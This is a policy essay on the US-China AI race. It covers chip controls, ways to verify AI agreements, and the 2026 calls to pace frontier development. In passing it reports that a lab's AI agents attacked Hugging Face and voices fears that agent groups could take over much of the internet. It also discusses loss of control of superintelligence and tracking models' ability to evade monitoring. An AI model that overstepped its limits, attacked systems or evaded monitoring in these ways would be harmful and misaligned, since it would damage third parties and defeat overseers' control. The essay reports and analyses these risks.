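| Epoch AI, 16 October 2026 | Open-weight models with the frontier, on cybersecurity | Six to seven months |

The results differ partly because they cover different skills and dates. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro a week after Epoch AI's estimate. A developer can also fall behind on hacking by choice. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

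Neither measurement of the gap between the two countries is exact. China could be closer than it appears in the table, because some Chinese companies keep their best models closed, or further behind, because American laboratories have stronger models that they have not released.

A lead of a few months can still improve security. The organisations with early access to Claude Mythos could repair flaws before most attackers had a comparable tool. But this benefit lasts only until rivals catch up, and it goes only to defenders who use the time to make repairs.

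### Could AI research make a lead grow?

Some supporters of strict chip controls expect AI-assisted research to widen a short lead, which would make it harder for China to catch up.

The best evidence that AI is speeding up its own development comes from METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research.

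Faster research could widen a lead in ability even if the lead in time stays the same. Suppose the leader is six months ahead when its research speed doubles, and its rival's speed doubles six months later. In those six months, the leader makes what used to be a year's progress while the rival makes half a year's, so the gap in ability doubles. Once the rival also works at double speed, it can cover that gap in six months. It is still six months behind, but it faces a much stronger opponent at any given moment. If the rival's research never speeds up, it falls further behind every month.

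METR's assessment does not show which of these is happening. It covers only one company, Anthropic, which redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Chinese laboratories may be speeding up too. American companies could slow their rivals by keeping their best research models in-house, because rivals cannot distil a model they cannot query. Spies could still steal those models.

Even a growing lead might not let a country dominate others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a series of levels. A country at level 30 might overpower one at level 15 but not one at level 29. They also cite research suggesting that military power will depend on having large numbers of weapons such as drones, which AI cannot produce without factories. And if AI improved itself so quickly that one country got far ahead, that country would be more likely to lose control of it.

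### Do chip controls widen the gap?

Chinese models caught up while American chip controls were in force, but they might have caught up faster without them.

Abiri thinks the controls have done little to preserve the American lead. He points to DeepSeek, which spent about $6 million training a model that performed about as well as one from OpenAI, though its total costs were probably much higher. But DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers and could legally sell to them until late 2023. So DeepSeek's success is better evidence of a loophole in the early controls than of what a company can do without good chips.

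Abiri also cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies, in which those affected by the controls spent more on research and filed more patents. But the study didn't cover AI developers, and a company can file more patents and still be unable to make enough advanced chips.

On the other side, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The American rule on rented chips had been in force for only two weeks by early December, so its effect does not yet show in any comparison of models. Chips will also matter more if AI does more of the research, because automated researchers need computing power to run.

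The controls therefore probably slow Chinese developers, and stricter ones could slow them more. The measurements so far do not show that the gap has widened.

### Do rules slow developers down?

Against companies' warnings that regulation could cost America its lead, Abiri cites cases in which clear rules or standards saved time:

- IBM reported that common standards for documenting the origin of data cut the time it took to clear outside data for use by 58 per cent.
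- Britain's financial regulator lets companies test new products under supervision, which shortened the average authorisation by 40 per cent.
- The US drug regulator's median review time fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after a series of reforms that began in 1992.

None of these cases shows that a developer moves faster with rules than without them. IBM adopted its standards voluntarily. The other two cases compare faster regulation with slower regulation, and drug companies pay fees that help fund the American reviewers. Abiri also cites a survey about digital assets, not AI, in which 57 per cent of institutional investors called clear regulation the main thing that would help the market grow.

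One of his examples supports his opponents' argument. Baidu, a Chinese technology company, had to hold back its ERNIE Bot for roughly six months, twice the gap Raschka found between public models, while regulators completed a security assessment. But Baidu's researchers could keep working during the delay, and most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks.

How much a rule slows a country in an AI race depends on which stage of development it affects. Requiring companies to report incidents within 15 days delays almost nothing, while requiring a licence before training starts could delay a company by months. Abiri is right that most oversight does not threaten a country's lead, but a government that wants strict licensing should acknowledge the delay and argue that it is worthwhile.

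### Does being first bring security?

Many AI rules are security measures, which is Abiri's best argument against dropping them. Labels that record where a video came from can help platforms detect foreign propaganda. In May 2023, a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly pushed down share prices. Screening synthetic DNA orders and testing models before release make it harder to build a biological weapon. In the longer term, a government that has given up its powers over developers may be unable to stop a dangerous system.

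Such rules have limited reach, because an American labelling law does not bind a Russian propagandist who runs a downloaded model at home. Abiri acknowledges that open models need internationally coordinated oversight. His argument also shows that dropping certain rules is dangerous, but not that a lead is worthless. A government can subsidise power stations and restrict chip exports while still requiring DNA screening.

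The claim that a lead gives a country time for safety also assumes that the country is willing to use the time that way. Rendall and colleagues observe that the Trump administration wants global dominance but has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what people intend. They quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind.

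Racing also leaves less time to study models, even before anyone has gained a lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Tests that reveal a danger are of little use to a developer who feels unable to stop. Miles Brundage describes a similar pressure among companies in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues. Around 2023, developers sometimes held back finished models for many months. By 2025, they typically gave outside testers a few days or weeks, although more practised testing explains part of the change.

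### Could the winner still lose?

*The Manhattan Trap* accepts the assumption that the first superintelligence would bring decisive military power. It argues that this same assumption makes racing self-defeating, because a country would have to get past three barriers to win.

War is the first barrier to gaining security by racing. If China believed that an American project would soon make Chinese nuclear weapons useless, it would have a reason to attack the data centres before the project was finished. The United States would lose its lead if spies stole the model, but preventing theft would give China more reason to attack. China might not attack if it thought it could still win, but in a race that close neither country would have time to spare for safety.

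A country that avoided war would still have to keep control of its AI. It would probably need a very rapid jump in AI ability to gain a decisive advantage before others could respond. After such a jump, the methods that controlled the earlier AI might fail on the far more capable one, and engineers would have little time to find new methods.

The last barrier to security is concentrated power. Even an obedient superintelligence would give the few people who command it the means to overthrow their own government. A fast, secret project would leave courts and legislators little chance to prevent this, so an American victory could destroy the democracy it was meant to protect.

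These dangers compound because a country must get past all three barriers. If it had a 90 per cent chance of getting past each one, its chance of getting past them all would be about 73 per cent.

The political scientist James Fearon, also writing in Kreps and colleagues, doubts that a country with AGI could reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, as both the race and the trap assume. The defender could use decoys, act unpredictably and disconnect systems from networks, and the attacker could never rehearse the actual strike. If Fearon is right, winning the race is worth less and a rival has less reason to start a war to prevent it. But Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe, so a mistaken fear of a first strike could also cause a war.

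Rendall and colleagues also see reasons to doubt that a rival would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and few would readily bomb a nuclear power's data centres. Still, the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and a race would add to tensions over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

The paper's "triple risk" consists of losing the race, provoking a war and losing control of AI. It includes losing the race because American racing could push China into a contest that China then wins. The paper gives no overall probability for these outcomes. Two of its three authors also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so the two papers are not independent support for the same conclusion.

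### How do the odds change the answer?

*The Manhattan Trap* gives an example in which racing is the rational choice. The United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, which it considers as bad as losing control. The first row below shows this example, with losing control counted as a loss of 100. Each of the other rows changes one assumption.

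| Chance of losing control if the US builds it | Chance that China builds it if the US holds back | Loss if China builds it | Expected loss from racing | Expected loss from holding back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 100 | 10 | 20 |
| **25%** | 20% | 100 | 25 | 20 |
| 10% | 20% | **40** | 10 | 8 |
| 10% | **5%** | 100 | 10 | 5 |

Racing is better only in the first row. Even there, it stops being better if the chance of losing control exceeds 20 per cent, if Chinese superintelligence would be less than half as bad as losing control, or if an agreement or a threat makes a Chinese project unlikely enough. The example leaves out war, which would make racing worse, and the benefits of a safe superintelligence, which would make it better.

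Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also take the rival's choice into account. They start with payoffs that favour racing and change one payoff at each stage of their argument. The numbers below are a country's payoffs in each situation.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of racing's advocates | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
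| A mutual race is more dangerous than they think | 3 | 4 | 0 | **1** |
| The winner may not be able to dominate | 3 | **3** | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation brings extra benefits | **5** | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first two rows are both prisoner's dilemmas, so racing remains the best choice even when a mutual race is more dangerous. When racing alone is worth only 3, racing is still better if the rival races and no worse if the rival holds back. Only the benefits of cooperation, such as shared safety research and a lower risk of war, change the best choice, because they turn the race into a stag hunt. In the last row, a country does better to hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too.

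The case against racing therefore depends heavily on cooperation being worth 5 instead of 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their numbers matters, so one-third is not an estimate. But changing the last row shows what the disagreement is about:

- **Winning is worth more.** If racing alone is worth 4.5, the rival's chance of holding back must exceed two-thirds. If it is worth 6, a country should race whatever its rival does.
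- **A mutual race is worse than defeat.** If it is worth −1, a country should hold back even when its rival is certain to race. This would fit someone who thinks a race could well end in human extinction.
- **Cooperation is worth far more.** *The Manhattan Trap* gives 10 for mutual restraint and 1 for a mutual race. If a country that races alone gets 2 and the one left behind gets 0, a one-in-nine chance that the rival will hold back is enough.

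Whether a country races also affects how likely its rival is to race. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum saw few signs of a true race to AGI: governments invested little in frontier models, researchers moved between countries, and many developers published their weights. If the United States started racing, it could persuade China to do the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless.

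A country that holds back from racing might still be able to stop a rival from winning. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that countries deter each other by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close to superintelligence, with missiles as a last resort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could work for a while, but not forever, because better algorithms will eventually let developers build powerful models without huge data centres. If companies also learned to keep hackers out, missiles would be the only threat left, and a country that misjudged what was happening inside one building could start a nuclear war.

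## Could rivals agree on limits and check them?

Rivals could check a limit on the largest AI data centres fairly well today, because the buildings are hard to hide and few companies make the chips. They do not yet have a reliable way to check what a data centre is doing without learning its owner's secrets. The United States and China have not agreed to limit either the largest data centres or what data centres are used for. Their incident channel is a confidence-building measure that needs no such checks because it restricts nobody.

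### What could an agreement limit?

| Limit on | Example | What a rival can see from outside | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | No training run above a set number of operations | Large data centres, power lines, chip sales | Better algorithms need less compute |
| Capability | No model that can do AI research without people | Test scores of public models | Developers can keep a model secret |
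| Uses | No AI help with biological weapons | Almost nothing | The same model can do permitted and banned work |
| Speed | A wait before a new model helps to build the next one | Release dates | Most progress happens inside the laboratory |

The limits that are easiest to observe, such as caps on compute, are the least closely tied to danger. Chips are not harmful in themselves, and two models built with the same amount of compute can differ greatly in ability. A ban on using AI for biological weapons addresses the danger directly, but a rival would have to read a laboratory's queries to check that its scientists were complying. Many proposals for strict limits therefore start with compute and treat it as a rough substitute for capability.

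### How would a country check?

Suppose two countries agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a developer might get 40 per cent of that in practice. A training run at the limit would need about 29,000 H100s for 100 days.

Each country would first declare its advanced chips and data centres, and the other would check the list against production and sales. If chipmakers had sold a country a million chips and it declared 900,000, the missing 100,000 would be enough for three secret runs at once. A declaration also reveals the size and location of data centres, which an enemy could use to choose targets in a war. Governments could exchange such lists now, but smuggling would leave gaps, and American sales records do not cover chips that China makes itself. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommended in August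 2026 that US officials keep a register of American chips and that Congress require the chips to confirm their location.

Inspectors could then visit the declared sites, count the chips and see how cables connect them, since a large training run needs thousands of chips working together. This would catch a false declaration, but it would also show a rival how the owner builds and protects its data centres. Inspectors who could log in to the computers might also see model weights and customers' data. Governments know how to do this kind of inspection. According to IFP, governments that wanted a reliable agreement today would probably have to use large-scale inspections or shut data centres down.

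Counting chips does not show what they did, because the same chips can answer customers' questions one month and train a model the next. IFP describes four ways to find out:

- **Metering.** Devices in the data centre record its power use and similar signals. Training and serving customers leave different patterns, so a meter could reveal a large training run without copying any data, but not what the model had learned.
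- **Chip mechanisms.** Secure hardware inside each chip vouches for how the owner has used it. The owner has the chip, however, and can try to tamper with it.
- **Spot checks.** The developer keeps a record of its work, and an automated system repeats a random sample of the steps to see whether the results match.
- **AI inspectors.** An AI system that both sides trust reads the confidential records and reports only whether the developer broke the agreement. Its operators then wipe its memory.

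If 5 per cent of the recorded steps were false, 20 spot checks would have a 64 per cent chance of hitting at least one, and 60 would have a 95 per cent chance. But a developer that trained its model on undeclared chips would pass every check, so spot checks are reliable only if the count of chips is accurate. IFP considers none of these methods mature and says that, by optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on them.

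Whistleblowers can report things that no meter detects, such as a secret project or a plan to cheat. They can also expose secrets unrelated to the agreement. Whistleblowing already works to some extent in countries with a free press and legal protection for people who come forward. But a Chinese engineer who told Washington about a hidden data centre would risk a long prison sentence, so the United States could not count on hearing from one.

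Governments can use their own intelligence agencies to check on a rival without its permission. Satellites can photograph construction, infrared sensors can pick up waste heat, and spies can follow shipments of chips. These methods are the main way to find sites that a country has not declared. They already work for the largest data centres, which use as much electricity as a city, but they work much less well for a few thousand chips in an ordinary building. A government that accuses its rival of cheating may also have to reveal how it found out. If countries want a deal before the technical methods are ready, IFP expects intelligence agencies to do much of the checking. It wants American agencies to spy on Chinese laboratories' executives and computer systems, which is unlikely to build trust with Beijing.

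### Why do limits on compute wear out?

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, which Epoch AI calls a gain in software efficiency. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 29,000 chips today would take about 4,800 next year and 800 the year after. A fixed limit on computing would therefore allow more capable models every year.

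Governments could lower the limit each year to keep up, but compliance would become harder to check. Satellites can find a site with 29,000 chips more easily than one with 800. A limit that low would also affect universities and ordinary businesses.

The limit in the example would already miss some capable models. DeepSeek's published figures for its V3 model of December 2024 imply about 3 × 10²⁴ training operations, roughly a thirtieth of the limit, yet V3 came close to the best American models of its time on many tests. Compute limits cannot hold AI at a chosen level of ability, but they can slow a race for a few years, because a developer with better algorithms can still do more with more chips.

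### Nuclear and biological weapons

Nuclear arms control shows that rivals can check each other when they limit things they can count. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011 until February 2026, allowed each side up to 1,550 deployed warheads and up to 18 inspections a year. Each missile had its own identification number. When inspectors counted the warheads on a missile, the host country could cover each one to hide its design. But inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023 during the war in Ukraine.

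The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of employees. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. In 2001 the United States rejected an inspection system that other countries had drafted. It argued, as critics of AI inspections do now, that inspections would fail to catch cheats and would expose companies' secrets.

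Advanced chips resemble nuclear weapons in that they are physical, expensive and hard to make. Algorithms and model weights are more like biology, where the same fermenter can grow vaccines or anthrax. A model can help with either, and its files are easier to hide than a missile. An agreement on chips could therefore borrow much from New START, while an agreement on how AI is used would have most of the weaknesses of the Biological Weapons Convention.

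Checks on AI may also have less room for error than checks on nuclear weapons. Fifty hidden warheads would barely have changed the balance between two countries with more than a thousand each. But if the first superintelligence brought a decisive strategic advantage, a single hidden project could change the balance completely, and other countries couldn't wait ten years for a defector to reveal it. A government that expects only gradual progress could accept much weaker checks.

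### An inspection agency

Some proposals would give the job of checking to an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA helps countries use nuclear power and inspects them to make sure they are not diverting material to weapons. An AI agency could offer a similar bargain, with access to chips or models for countries that accept inspections. (Stafford and Trager's model of such a bargain came up earlier.)

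The main objection is that inspectors would learn too much sensitive information at the sites they visited and would miss any sites they didn't know about. Iraq accepted IAEA inspections of its declared sites in the 1980s while running a secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA later gained wider powers to look for undeclared work in countries that agreed to them. Supporters of an AI agency can reply that intelligence agencies would help find hidden sites, and that spot checks and meters would reveal less sensitive information than an inspector who could log in to the computer systems.

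That reply depends on technology that nobody has shown can catch a determined cheat. IFP suggests testing it with a contest. Teams would run real AI work on small clusters of chips, sign mock agreements, and win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team had cheated. IFP also proposes a pilot data centre with verification built in.

The Council on Foreign Relations points out that time is also a problem. IFP reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to fully automate AI research by 2028. Governments would struggle to negotiate a treaty and train inspectors by then. The United States and China could start sooner by checking only each other.

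### A joint laboratory

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that disarmament is the wrong model for AI. Giving up missiles frees money for hospitals, whereas a country that forgoes advanced AI may also lose new medicines and economic growth. They would rather the United States and China reach powerful AI at the same time.

Sharing AI models would take almost no resources, since the United States and China could each use a copy of the same model. But a promise to share is hard to believe, because either country could keep its best model and hand over a worse one. Goldstein and Salib propose a laboratory that both governments would own and that would stay ahead of every other. It might be a merger of OpenAI and DeepSeek, called "OpenSeek". Both governments would put their AI investment into it, and it would hire the best researchers from each country.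 It would build one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would split the compute for running models roughly equally, because a country that ran one copy of the same model for every 10,000 its rival ran would still be far weaker.

Either country could use what its researchers learned at the joint laboratory to build something better in secret. Goldstein and Salib answer that a rival laboratory would struggle without the best people and most of the chips. That is reasonable, but each side would still have to check where the other's chips and people were, so a joint laboratory reduces the need for verification without removing it. It would also be hard to persuade Washington to accept the equal split. IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI compute as China, and American policy aims to widen that gap.

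### A conditional moratorium

A moratorium would stop the most dangerous development until developers met certain conditions. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supported it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, signed the call. Roussel and colleagues report that 64 per cent of Americans in the institute's polling thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe.

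The main objection, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, is that a moratorium in one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion as it works towards superintelligence.

This is a good argument against stopping alone. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Anthropic has likewise written that a meaningful pause would require well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to be able to verify that the others had stopped. A mutual moratorium can be in each state's interest if both fear a catastrophe enough, but Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that it could still be unworkable without verification.

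A moratorium also has to define which training runs it bans before they start. Developers cannot be sure how capable a model will be before they train it, so governments would have to ban training above some level of compute or some test score. Companies could keep improving their algorithms and buying chips during the moratorium, so the longer it lasted, the faster a country that broke it could reach superintelligence.

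### The calls for pacing in 2026

Supporters of pacing want to slow frontier development without stopping it. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", as Fortune (2026) reported. They included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

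Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. The blogger TheZvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a rough count that put the signatories at 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. He also quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity. Soares thought the signatories were "softpedaling", because "emerging risks" could mean anything from today's hacking incidents to human extinction. TheZvi replies that the vagueness let people who disagree about the danger make the same request.

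But governments cannot enforce a vague request. In IFP's more exact version, officials and companies would agree beforehand on thresholds for which kinds of automated AI research are too risky. A company that crossed one would move chips and researchers to safety work or to wider use of existing AI. IFP warns that without better verification, governments would have only crude measures to rely on, and "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing.

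By September, some of the signatories wanted an immediate slowdown. Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already paused parts of its frontier development after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly behaved group of agents could do. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger, and proposed three steps:

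- Companies give outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees. Anthropic committed to this at once.
- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Governments would have to help, since competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones that each side can verify.

The embedded evaluators matter most for checking because they could see unreleased models and training methods that satellites and public tests miss. But Beijing would have little reason to believe an American evaluator in an American company, and Washington would have little reason to believe a Chinese evaluator in a Chinese company. The first two steps could slow American companies without assuring either government about the other.

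On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. He still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable". Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. The 14-day wait is short, but outsiders could check it if they had access to the company's records.

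The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that laboratories would agree on each limit and raise it only once they had adequate safeguards. This plan limits capability, whereas Amodei mostly wants to control the speed of development. If companies judge their own safeguards, though, the plan has the same weakness as the promises they made in Seoul in 2024.

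### How should a limit measure capability?

Earlier in November, Pachocki had suggested basing common limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and lower is better for both. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (TheZvi, 2026) quotes Pachocki as writing that OpenAI published its own figures even though they would show competitors where it stood.

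In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea on 4 December and published Anthropic's figures in return, but gave three reasons why loss is a poor limit. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarises these reasons.

Loss does not measure what a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and gets feedback. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's internal scale of overall ability and o1 scores 142.5. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, because GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, even though it scores only 137 and o3 scores 149.

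Developers could also cheat easily by changing their training methods so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. And a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed practice tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, ability still rose 52 per cent as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95 per cent interval: 35 to 75 per cent). If the same holds for closed models, which Ivanov stresses is uncertain, the limit could at most halve the speed of progress. That would slow development substantially but would not put a ceiling on it, since models would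 keep getting more capable.

Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These metrics measure the danger more directly, but outsiders need far more access to check them. A company that redacts such evidence at home, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment, is unlikely to show it to a Chinese inspector.

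### Who gains from a slowdown?

Leading companies may want a slowdown because it protects their lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accuses Amodei of this. Karpf agrees that a commercial race is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. He argues that even if Amodei is sincere, he should not be the one to set the pace. Amodei gives critics some support by promising that pacing would work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

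Supporters can reply that Anthropic has accepted burdens without waiting for its rivals, including outside evaluators and a delayed model. Amodei has also asked for legislation, which would let elected officials set the rules. These actions could still be self-interested, because a short delay hurts a leader less than it hurts a company trying to catch up, and large companies can afford audits more easily than small ones.

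Who gains depends mostly on the kind of limit. Suppose the leader's best model scores 100 on some ability scale and its rival's scores 80. If both may improve by at most 10 points a year, the leader stays 20 points ahead while the rule lasts. If neither may go above 110, the leader soon has to stop and the rival can catch up. A leading company that wanted only to protect its position would prefer the limit on yearly improvement.

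Countries also have to choose between a speed limit and a fixed ceiling. A speed limit would keep China behind, so Beijing would want something in return, most obviously more chips. But Amodei wants to keep export controls during any talks, and IFP wants to tighten them. IFP puts the American lead at about eight months and thinks better policy could extend it to more than two years in the best case. A longer lead would give American companies more time for safety work and Washington more leverage, but the further behind China expects to be, the less it gains from a rule that keeps it there. Beijing would find a fixed ceiling easier to accept, but the United States would have to give up its lead.
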